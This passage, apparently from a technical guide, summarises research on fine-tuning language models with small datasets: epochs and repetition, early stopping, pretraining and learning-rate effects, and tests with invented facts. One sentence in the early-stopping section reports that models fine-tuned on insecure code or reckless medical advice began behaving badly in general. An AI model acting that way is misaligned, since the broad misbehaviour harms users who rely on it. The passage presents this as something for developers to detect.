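Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from repetition in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Every run in the table below made 51,200 updates, each on one solution, so runs with more epochs used fewer different solutions. The scores are average accuracy on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and 2025, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

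| Epochs | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher, depending on the test, after 128 epochs on 400 solutions than after one epoch on 51,200. By 32 epochs, all three models had memorised their training solutions, meaning that their top prediction for each token was almost always correct. Olmo's validation loss rose substantially with more epochs, while its accuracy improved and then levelled off.

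The smallest model did best with 8 epochs, then lost more than half its accuracy as the number of epochs increased. That could be overfitting, but each row of the table also has fewer solutions than the one above it, so it's unclear whether the drop came from too much repetition or too little variety.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) supports the main result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. Training for eight epochs on 2,500 examples did better than training for one epoch on 20,000, with 640 updates in each case.

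Much of the benefit came from learning to finish. These models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and Kopiczko and colleagues cut them off at 30,000. A model that is still reasoning at that point gets no credit. Their breakdown of Olmo's results on GPQA shows how much this mattered:

| Epochs | Attempts finished (%) | Correct among finished attempts (%) | Correct among all attempts (%) |
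|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 43 | 13 |
| 4 | 62 | 46 | 28 |
| 16 | 99 | 41 | 40 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Overall accuracy tripled because the model finished three times as often, while its accuracy on finished attempts barely changed. Its reasoning may still have improved somewhat, because the problems it finished after one epoch were probably mostly the easier ones, and it still got 41% right when it finished nearly all the problems.

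Another experiment suggests that the content of the solutions mattered little. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo on solutions that reached the right answer and another on solutions that reached a wrong one. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, while the copy trained on right ones scored 23.4%. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

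There is little reason to expect the same benefit with short factual answers. A model that answers with a part number or a torque figure rarely has trouble finishing, so it has much less to gain from learning when to stop. Training on a wrong torque figure also teaches the model that wrong figure, whereas a wrong derivation can still teach it how to set out a derivation.

*MeMo* (2026) trained models on factual question-answer pairs so that they could serve as a memory for another model. Most did best after two epochs, with tiny gains or slight losses after that, which the paper attributes to overfitting. But the datasets had between 660,000 and 1.6 million pairs, with a lot of overlapping text, so one epoch could repeat similar material many times. The best number of epochs for 200 unrelated facts could be much higher.

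The two sets of experiments also gave different results for how repetition affects other abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues found that training for many epochs on 200 solutions reduced general knowledge less than training for one epoch on a larger dataset with the same number of updates. O'Neill and colleagues found that extra epochs often damaged instruction-following. These results are compatible because the tests measured different abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues also started with models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so those models had less instruction-following ability to lose.

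### What early stopping should monitor

Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier saved version, when a measure on the validation set stops improving. Many developers use validation loss as that measure, but doing so would have ended training too soon in several of these experiments. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) gives another example, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained for 50 epochs to carry out tasks in a simulated household. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs, but success on new tasks could continue to improve much later. Training for as long as possible would also have been risky, because some later versions suddenly got worse.

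The measure should match how people will use the model. For an extractive system that shows an engineer a passage and an answer, the right measure is exact-match accuracy or F1 on new questions. If the system also shows how likely each answer is to be correct, the developer should also monitor validation loss, or adjust the probabilities after training.

Accuracy is a noisy measure on a small validation set, though. With 40 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 6.3 points. Comparing two versions of a model on the same questions removes only some of the noise. Suppose two versions are equally good overall, and exactly one of them is right on each of four questions. By chance alone, their accuracies will differ by at least 5 points about 63% of the time. A developer who picks the best of 20 epochs this way may be choosing one that scored highest mostly by chance.

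With 200 questions, five-fold cross-validation would reduce the standard error to 2.8 points. The developer can record accuracy after each epoch in all five runs and choose the number of epochs with the highest average. Repeating this with a few seeds would show whether accuracy peaks at the same epoch each time.

The learning rate complicates the choice. It usually falls towards zero during a run, so a version saved after two epochs of an eight-epoch run has trained at a higher rate than a model from a planned two-epoch run. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each number of epochs. When they kept the rate constant for all eight epochs in one test, validation loss was almost the same as with a falling rate (0.13 compared with 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. Once a developer has chosen the number of epochs, it is therefore worth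 training again with a schedule of that length.

Training loss is also worth watching because it shows whether a run has failed. If the loss is still close to the value that guessing would give, the model hasn't learned the task, and stopping early would make that worse.

The developer also needs to test the model outside the domain, since neither loss nor accuracy on domain questions would reveal damage elsewhere. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied models that began to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on insecure code. The bad behavior appeared, on average, 93% of the way through training, and in 71% of cases an earlier version of the model avoided it while keeping most of the new skill. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice caused the problem much sooner, 39% of the way through. No version of those models avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance,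 so the only remedy was to change the training data.

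## Experiments that vary the pretrained model

Most of the experiments so far changed the questions or the training but used the same pretrained model. To measure how much the pretrained model matters, researchers fine-tune different ones on the same examples. The bridge team blamed weak pretraining for the errors of the model it built itself, but that model was also much smaller than BERT.

"Better pretraining" can mean that a model was trained on more text, that its pretraining task was more like question answering, that it is larger, or that changing its weights during fine-tuning does less damage to what it has already learned. A model may have some of these advantages without the others, and in some experiments, pretraining on more text made models more easily damaged by changes to their weights.

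### More pretraining text

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compares RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

Grammar took the least pretraining text to learn. At picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, models pretrained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and pretraining on more text added only 6 points.

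The team also fine-tuned the models on five language-understanding tasks, including BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event and has only 400 training questions. On most of the tasks, scores rose fastest above 1 billion words of pretraining data, and only one task showed any sign of levelling off by 30 billion. A model can therefore have learned most of English grammar and still be a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

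The exact position of that rise is uncertain. No model was trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the position is estimated from a curve drawn through the results. The model with the most training data also trained on news and web pages, while the others trained only on Wikipedia and books.

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues discuss two other results that suggest less text can be enough. Raffel's team found that models pretrained on about 500 million words did about as well on similar tasks as models pretrained on 34 billion. Micheli's team found that pretraining on 100 megabytes of French text prepared a model for question answering about as well as pretraining on larger collections of up to 4 gigabytes.

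The number of pretraining updates may explain part of the disagreement. Raffel et al. gave every model the same number, so models with less text were trained on it many times. Pretraining of the small RoBERTa models was stopped early, so they probably had fewer updates as well as fewer words.

### Pretraining counted as extra task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, worked out how much task data pretraining is worth. They trained models to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. Suppose a pretrained model reaches a certain loss on new code after fine-tuning on $D_F$ characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch needs more Python to reach that loss, and the extra amount is $D_T$, the "effective data transferred". When fine-tuning data was scarce, this formula fitted well:

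$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those for the vocabulary. For pretraining on English text, the fitted values are $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 9.68 \times 774 \approx 142\text{ million}$$

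By the formula, pretraining was therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model had for fine-tuning. The chart of actual measurements shows roughly 1,000 times as much, so the formula is off by a factor of about two here.

With ten times as much Python to fine-tune on, $D_T$ grows by only half, to 215 million characters, which is 72 times the fine-tuning data. Pretraining therefore matters most when task data is scarce.

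The fitted values also depend on the kind of pretraining text. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, they became $k = 210{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, and the same example gives 546 million characters instead of 142 million.

Hernandez and colleagues also recorded when each model began to overfit. On their smallest dataset, of 100,000 tokens, pretrained models reached their best held-out loss in two to five times fewer epochs than models trained from scratch. Developers may therefore need to stop training sooner when they start from a pretrained model. However, the learning rate was still rising during much of this training, which may have affected the timing.

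These experiments compare models of the same size with and without pretraining, but they don't vary the amount of pretraining. They also measure code prediction rather than question answering, and even their smallest dataset is ten times the size of a set of 200 question-answer pairs of 50 tokens each.

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did vary the amount. He took 15 versions of Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. He fine-tuned each on small subsets of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs, and fitted this formula to the held-out loss:

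$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

$p$ is the number of pretraining steps, and $f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. More pretraining shrinks $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ but not $G$, which Barnett calls the transfer gap and which represents how far the pretraining text is from the task.

The largest transfer gap was for an encyclopedia of made-up people, with $A = 285$, $\alpha = 0.73$, $G = 2.57$, $\beta = 0.123$ and $E = 0.54$. The formula predicts these losses:

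| Pretraining steps | 200 examples | 800 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.84 | 2.48 |
| 10,000 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| 143,000 | 1.90 | 1.69 |

Early in pretraining, ten times as much pretraining lowers the loss far more than four times as many fine-tuning examples. After 10,000 steps, quadrupling the examples lowers it more than multiplying the pretraining by 14. By the end of pretraining, $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ has fallen to 0.05, so more text of the same kind would barely lower the loss.

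That result makes sense for invented people, because web text doesn't contain their biographies. The same would apply to a closed-book model learning a machine's unpublished torque settings. For recent mathematics papers, which resemble text the model had already trained on, the transfer gap was only 0.17. But Barnett measured how well the models predicted text, and a lower loss on an encyclopedia doesn't guarantee correct answers to questions about it.

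### A pretraining task closer to question answering

BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, which often requires only the neighbouring words. To answer a question, a model has to match the question to a phrase that may be anywhere in the passage. Ram and colleagues designed a pretraining task that teaches this matching, and called the resulting model Splinter.

Their program looks for phrases that occur more than once in a passage. In a passage about the founding of the United Nations, for example, "Roosevelt" appears three times. The program keeps one occurrence and replaces the other two with a question marker. The model then has to find the remaining "Roosevelt", using the words around each marker as clues. This turns ordinary text into something like extractive questions without anyone writing them.

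Splinter also changes the output layer. The standard method compares every token with the same two vectors, $s$ and $e$, whatever the question. Splinter computes a new pair for each question from $x_q$, the model's vector for the question marker:

$$s_q = S x_q, \qquad e_q = E x_q$$

$S$ and $E$ are trainable matrices. During fine-tuning, the program adds the same marker to the end of each real question, so the task is nearly the same as in pretraining.

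For comparison, the team pretrained a second model to predict hidden phrases, using the same text, code and settings. Both have about 110 million parameters. These are their F1 scores on SQuAD, each averaged over five random training sets except in the last row:

| Training questions | Hidden-phrase model | Splinter | Splinter's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.2 | 54.6 | 36.4 |
| 64 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 19.4 |
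| 128 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 16.9 |
| 256 | 67.1 | 76.8 | 9.7 |
| 512 | 73.4 | 80.1 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 5.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 92.0 | 92.2 | 0.2 |

Splinter's lead shrinks as the number of training questions grows because the other model learns from them to connect a question with a distant phrase, which Splinter can already do before fine-tuning. Sixteen questions are too few for a model pretrained only to fill in gaps to learn this, but all of SQuAD is more than enough. Scores above 90 also leave little room for a lead.

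Every run with up to 240 questions had 200 updates, so the other model's early rise from 18.2 to 55.8 came from having more questions rather than more training.

Ram and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning on 128 questions changed the vectors each model produced for the same text. The similarity between the vectors before and after fine-tuning was 0.89 for Splinter and 0.19 for the hidden-phrase model, where 1 means no change in direction. This agrees with the work on intrinsic dimension, in which better-pretrained models needed smaller changes to learn a task.

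Splinter's 17-point lead with 128 questions is partly due to its output layer, since the hidden-phrase model had the standard one. Giving that model Splinter's layer improved its scores, sometimes substantially. But most of the gain with very few questions required both the layer and the new pretraining task.

Two datasets written by subject experts are closer to what a specialist would face. With 128 training questions, Splinter led by 11.0 points on BioASQ (biomedicine) and by 21.7 on TextbookQA (school science). With 1,024 questions, the leads were 2.0 and 8.8. On TextbookQA, the lead was smaller with 16 questions than with 128, because Splinter scored only 19.4 with 16. An advantage from pretraining may not appear until the model has seen enough examples to learn what the answers look like.

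The scores cover only the test questions, so they don't show whether the weaker models overfitted or never learned their training answers.

### Larger models

Wang, Khabsa and Ma (2020), in *To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain*, also found that the advantage from pretraining shrinks as the training set grows. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the star ratings of reviews and compared it with an LSTM, an older and much smaller type of network, which they trained from scratch. With 1% of the Yelp reviews, about 60,000, the larger version of RoBERTa was right 76.4% of the time and the LSTM 67.4%. With 90% of the reviews, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points.

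Those two models differ in size and design as well as pretraining, so comparing the two sizes of RoBERTa is a better test of size. On the same reviews, the larger RoBERTa led by 1.6 points with 1% of the data (60,000 reviews) and by 0.4 points with 90%. The extra size therefore helped most when there was the least data, although even 60,000 reviews is hundreds of times larger than a typical domain dataset.

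Hernandez and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes. In their formula, a model ten times larger benefits 2.4 times as much from pretraining. When they trained increasingly large models on the same small Python dataset, those trained from scratch eventually stopped improving, while the pretrained ones continued to improve, though more slowly than with plenty of data.

The largest pretrained models did not do worst on new code, which suggests that extra parameters do not mainly help a model memorise. But the effects of size and pretraining are hard to separate, because a larger model also learns more from the same text. A developer who switches from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one changes both the model's size and how much it learned in pretraining.

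### When more pretraining gives a worse result

More pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on example conversations, it did over 2% worse than the other version on several standard benchmarks and up to 3% worse at following instructions, the skill the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

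They call this "catastrophic overtraining". It differs from overfitting because the excess training happens during pretraining and the damage appears only after fine-tuning. They didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

To look for a cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. Similarly, fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage to these models' ability to predict general text.

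Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this with a standard approximation. Let $L(\theta)$ be the pretrained model's loss on general text, and let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to its weights. The loss afterwards is roughly

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

The damage depends on how far the weights move, $\|\Delta\|$, and on the curvature $\kappa$, which measures how steeply the loss bends upwards in that direction. Researchers call a model with high curvature "sharp". More pretraining lowers $L(\theta)$ but can raise $\kappa$, as in this invented example:

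| Model | Loss before | Curvature | Loss after, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = 0.01$ | Loss after, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = 0.0025$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less pretraining | 3.00 | 10 | 3.05 | 3.01 |
| More pretraining | 2.90 | 40 | 3.10 | 2.95 |

The model with more pretraining starts out better but ends up worse if fine-tuning moves its weights the full distance. If the weights move only half as far, that model remains better. The approximation usually overestimated the damage in real models, so it is only a rough guide.

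A lower learning rate can keep the weights from moving far, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues tested this trade-off on models with 30 million parameters, choosing the best learning rate for each model and task. Even then, very long pretraining eventually worsened performance on two of the six fine-tuning tasks, and it worsened prediction of general text after fine-tuning on four. Neither happened with SIQA, the only question-answering dataset, which asks about social situations. This is only weak evidence that very long pretraining doesn't harm question answering, but it is a reason not to assume that the harm applies to every task.

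### The role of the learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the later saved versions of OLMo-1B had trained at lower rates as well as on more text.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (April 2026) that the falling learning rate is the main cause. A simple case shows how it could be. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ for a single weight $w$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta\lambda)w$. If $\eta\lambda$ is more than 2, each step overshoots the minimum at zero and lands further from it, so training cannot settle there. With a rate of 0.1, training therefore cannot settle where the curvature is above 20, while a rate of 0.01 raises that limit to 200. Language models use more complicated updates, so these exact limits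 don't apply, but a lower rate can still let training settle where the curvature is higher.

SmolLM3-3B is a useful test because its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues found that the model's sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, even as it trained on more text. When the rate fell, sharpness rose quickly, and fine-tuning began to destroy more of the model's general abilities. Sharpness followed the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus.

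The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Developers may change other things at the same time. For example, OLMo-2-1B was trained on a different mixture of text during the phase in which its learning rate fell.

Springer and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that the falling learning rate does not fully explain the increase in sensitivity. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of pretraining in every model, yet the models pretrained on more text were still more sensitive. However, longer runs spend more updates at low rates, which could give sharpness more time to build up.

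Watts and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the pretraining. In one experiment, they pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and varied only how long the learning rate took to fall. Before fine-tuning, the best model was the one whose learning rate fell over the last 20% of training. After fine-tuning on code, the model whose learning rate fell over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, had the best trade-off between learning the task and keeping general abilities.

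Another experiment used sharpness-aware minimisation during pretraining. This method favours weights that still work well after small changes. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the update from there, and applies it to the original weights. When the two models had been fine-tuned to the same loss on code, the loss on general text had risen by 0.1 for the model pretrained this way and by 0.5 for the ordinary one.

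The method also helped when the team used it only for a final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining. The resulting model had a slightly lower benchmark average before fine-tuning (42.9 instead of 43.2), but it lost 31% less than the ordinary version after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The method did not help when the model was fine-tuned on MusicPile, the only one of the four datasets from a specialist field outside mathematics, although it had helped smaller models there.

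Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters without ever lowering the learning rate. After fine-tuning, these models did better than models whose learning rate had been lowered, even where the others had been better before fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning can change which pretrained model performs better, a developer choosing between them should compare them after fine-tuning.

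The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters, and developers can control it. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates damaged general abilities more. They recommend the lowest rate that doesn't hurt task performance. But they measured task performance only on training examples, so their results can't show whether a low rate also narrows the generalisation gap.

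### How much applies to a few hundred domain questions

The comparison between Splinter and its matched model comes closest to the situation of a specialist with a few hundred questions. It used extractive questions, some written by subject experts, and kept the text, settings and number of parameters the same for both models. Together with the test of the output layer, it is good evidence that a pretraining task closer to question answering improves performance on new questions. But both models are tiny by current standards, and neither can generate free-form answers.

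The experiments of Watts and colleagues isolate the effect of pretraining at least as well, as do the small models of Springer and colleagues, which differ only in how much text they were pretrained on. Both teams mainly measured how much general ability the models lost in fine-tuning. This loss could affect a domain system that relies on facts or skills from pretraining, but it isn't the same as doing badly on new questions from the same source as the training data.

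None of these experiments fine-tuned a current model on a few hundred domain questions while changing only its pretraining. Pretraining a large model several times would be very expensive, but researchers could avoid that cost by using saved versions of an open model. They could fine-tune two versions of SmolLM3-3B, one saved just before its learning rate began to fall and one from the end of pretraining, on the same 200 questions from COVID-QA, trying several learning rates and random seeds. After every epoch, they could measure accuracy on the training questions and on questions about other articles. If the later version started out better but its accuracy on the other articles began to fall sooner, that would connect catastrophic overtraining to overfitting on small datasets. To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the extra text, they would also need to continue pretraining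 the earlier version on the same text at a constant learning rate.

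## Experiments that plant new facts and test their use

Ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't show whether a closed-book model failed to generalise or lacked the facts. To separate the two, researchers train a model on facts it is very unlikely to know, then ask it the trained question, a paraphrase of that question, and a question whose answer depends on the fact. A correct answer to the trained question shows that the model memorised the fact, so missing information can't explain failures on the other two.

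Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, invented 25 people with random names such as Falekefud Rabajevu and gave each a weight, height, age, job, favourite colour and home town. A model that has learned Falekefud's weight in pounds should also be able to tell whether it is over 150.

### Changing the wording of a trained question

Wu, Wu and Zou fine-tuned commercial models from 2024 on 150 questions about the invented people and, separately, on 50 questions about news from September 2024, which was too recent for the models to have seen. These are the results for three OpenAI models, in per cent, with accuracy before fine-tuning in brackets where they report it:

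| Question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, as trained | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| News, year changed | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| People, as trained | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| People, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| People, yes or no | 45 (38) | 54 (63) | 61 (57) |
| People, comparing two | 30 (37) | 29 (35) | 39 (34) |

One news question was about the temperature at the first pitch of a baseball game. GPT-4o learned the correct answer, 103 degrees Fahrenheit, but answered 93 when the question was reworded. It still answered 103 when only the date was changed, to the following year. The model seems to have linked the answer more to the question's wording than to the game.

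Changing the year is a harsh test, though, because the new date was in the future and the right response was to decline. Every training question had an answer, and the instructions required a short phrase, so the training data contained no examples of declining. The reworded news questions also had different instructions and a different layout, which may explain part of the drop.

A model can memorise every answer and still handle new wording, as GPT-4o mini did. Wu, Wu and Zou suggest that smaller models memorise new information more easily, but that can't explain why one model scored 98% on the reworded questions and another 56%, because all three models memorised all the news answers. The difference could come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works.

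These gaps are large, but they aren't overfitting in the strict sense. The OpenAI models had memorised most answers within 10 to 20 epochs, and their accuracy on altered questions could still improve after that. Google's two Gemini 1.5 models never got more than 6% of the trained questions right on these two datasets, so their results are not evidence about generalisation.

Replacing an old fact was harder. Wu, Wu and Zou trained the models on 50 changes to medical guidelines and then asked about patients to whom the changes applied. GPT-4o learned that routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, now starts at 75, but it still recommended the vaccine for a healthy 72-year-old, using the old threshold of 60. Across the three OpenAI models, accuracy was 60% to 96% on the trained guideline questions and 30% to 54% on the patient questions. The models also learned invented new names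 for functions in a software library, with at least 94% accuracy, but used them correctly in code at most 18% of the time. A specialist whose field has just revised its standards should therefore test whether the model can both state and apply the new rules.

### Training on several phrasings

If a model sees a question in only one wording, it can reduce its loss by linking the answer to those exact words. With ten wordings, only the subject and what the question asks about it stay the same.

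Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, used 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as a book and its author. They wrote or generated 20 phrasings per relation and kept ten for testing. Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the other ten, reached about 90% accuracy on the test phrasings. With only one training phrasing, ordinary fine-tuning did far worse than their two-stage method. Using more phrasings also adds training examples, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training.

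The two-stage method needs fewer phrasings. In the first stage, the model memorises pairs such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a new token with no meaning. In the second, it trains on half of those facts with a normal question, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. This teaches the model what [X] stands for, and it can then answer normal questions about the other half. For the author facts, with one question phrasing and one epoch in the second stage, the results were:

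| Epochs of rote training | Pairs recalled (%) | Accuracy on new phrasings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 35 |
| 6 | 100 | 89 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 |
| 20 | 100 | 98 |

The model had memorised every pair by epoch 6, but four more epochs improved its answers to new phrasings. Repetition also helped with the worked solutions, although that task is very different. Accuracy averaged 76% over all five relations after 20 epochs of rote training, so author facts were among the easier ones. When Wu, Das and colleagues left out [X] and had the model memorise bare pairs of names, the second stage did not help with new phrasings.

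Rewording some of the questions may therefore be enough if the dataset has many questions of the same type. In a set of 200 questions about 200 different kinds of fact, rewording some would help the others much less.

### Questions that combine two facts

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested whether models can chain planted facts. They took obscure facts from a biomedical database, and untuned models answered fewer than 5% of questions about them. They trained models on questions such as which gene or protein is found in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin), then tested them on "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" To answer immediately, a model has to recall IGFBP3 without writing it down, then use it to recall the drug.

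Dai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with LoRA on 1,000 facts for 50 epochs. The model then correctly answered 99.6% of the questions it had trained on, but only 12.4% of two-step questions. Five other models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 7.8% and 18.2% on the two-step questions. In tests with 100 to 10,000 facts, two-step accuracy never rose above 18%.

The same model got 77.4% on another type of question, which asks what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. The higher score need not reflect better reasoning, because the model had already memorised that protein as the answer for each drug separately and could answer by recalling either fact.

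Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to write out two steps of reasoning raised its accuracy on two-step questions from 12.4% to 39.0%. Once it has written the result of the first step, "IGFBP3", the remaining step is almost the same as a question it was trained on. The same instruction lowered accuracy on the shared-answer questions to 39.8%, perhaps partly because the scoring program rejected any response without the label "Answer:".

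Putting the facts in the prompt works better still. In a similar test by Wu, Das and colleagues, which combined a person's mother with the mother's university, a smaller model scored 95% with both facts in the prompt. From memory it scored 14%, which rose to 36% after the longest rote training they tried. Shorter rote training made no difference, so only one result supports the improvement.

### Why a memorised fact may go unused

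A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for every token. Dai and colleagues took the vectors for the thing named in a two-step question, such as "embryo", copied them from one layer into another, and let the model continue from there. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4%. The copying added no new facts, since the vectors came from the same model reading the same question.

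This figure is an upper bound, because a question counted as solved if copying between any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 36 layers has 1,296 such pairs, and nobody knows in advance which will work. As a check, Dai and colleagues copied vectors from unrelated questions, which gave 19.4%. But they tried only one copy per layer here, which left far fewer chances to hit on the right answer and could explain some of the 31-point difference.

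Their explanation is that the model stores a new fact in its early or late layers, while the middle layers do the work of combining facts. A training question requires only that the right answer comes out at the end, so nothing forces the fact into the middle layers. After the model memorises the answer, the loss almost disappears. If $p$ is the probability of a one-token answer and $z$ is its score before the softmax, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is

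$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

The gradient is −0.5 at $p = 0.5$ but only −0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so further training at that point does little to spread the fact through the model.

The timing fits this explanation. Dai and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on the facts behind each two-step question and repeated the copying test during training. Qwen-2.5-7B eventually learned to answer the two-step question in 43 runs. In 63% of those runs, copying between some pair of layers already fully restored the answer at the epoch when the model memorised the facts. Without copying, the model was right in 5%. With LoRA, two smaller Qwen models memorised their facts after about 11 epochs on average. When they learned to answer the two-step question at all, they did so reliably from about epoch 17. Stopping as soon as training accuracy reached 100% would have missed this improvement.

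The vanishing loss may be only part of the explanation. Dai and colleagues used a version of Adam, which rescales updates when gradients are small, so the weights can keep changing even when the loss is tiny.

They also tested the explanation by changing the training. They added a second term to the loss, which pulls the vector for the named thing in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one:

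$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{middle}} - h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\lambda = 1$, two-step accuracy, averaged over three seeds, rose from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, so over 80% of the two-step answers were still wrong. The models still recalled about 98% of the trained facts. This is good evidence that the location of a fact matters, but weaker evidence about the direction in which facts need to move, because in a pilot experiment, pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 helped about as much as the reverse.

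Full fine-tuning did better than LoRA for some models. When each run trained on only the facts for one question, two Qwen models correctly answered about 60% of the two-step questions after full fine-tuning and about a third after LoRA. Two Llama models answered roughly 30% with either method. But this isn't a fair test of LoRA, because every run used a learning rate of 0.00002, far below the roughly 0.001 that suited LoRA in the Baseten experiments.

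### Improvement on facts the model never saw

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write questions and documents about them, including news reports, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. They trained models on the documents, but not the questions, in a mixture that was 95% ordinary web text. When they raised the share of fiction to 50% or 100%, the models seemed to memorise the documents word for word without first getting better at predicting new ones.

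With 5% fiction, loss on held-out documents about the same events fell at first, then rose as the models saw the training documents repeatedly. This rise in loss is overfitting in the strict sense. It began almost immediately when the team trained on terse fact sheets, which also improved answers to questions the least. This result suggests that a plain list of facts is not the ideal training material. However, there were only about 66 training sheets, so the models saw each one much more often than each document, and this repetition could explain part of the difference.

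In another experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events, then gave it multiple-choice questions about all of them:

| Questions about | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9 | 45.3 |
| Events left out of training | 30.5 | 43.4 |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the trained events and by 12.9 points on events the model had never read about, so nearly all the improvement came from something other than learning the facts of those trained events. The model may have learned what answers in this kind of document look like. For example, the wrong option "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the questions, and the model had initially chosen it in over a quarter of the questions it newly got right.

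Without the left-out events, the 13-point improvement would have looked like new knowledge. Developers who test closed-book models can guard against this mistake by including questions about facts they kept out of training. Tests that reword a question about an invented person's weight are less vulnerable, because a model can't infer a random number from familiarity with the question style.

### Eliciting known facts and teaching new ones

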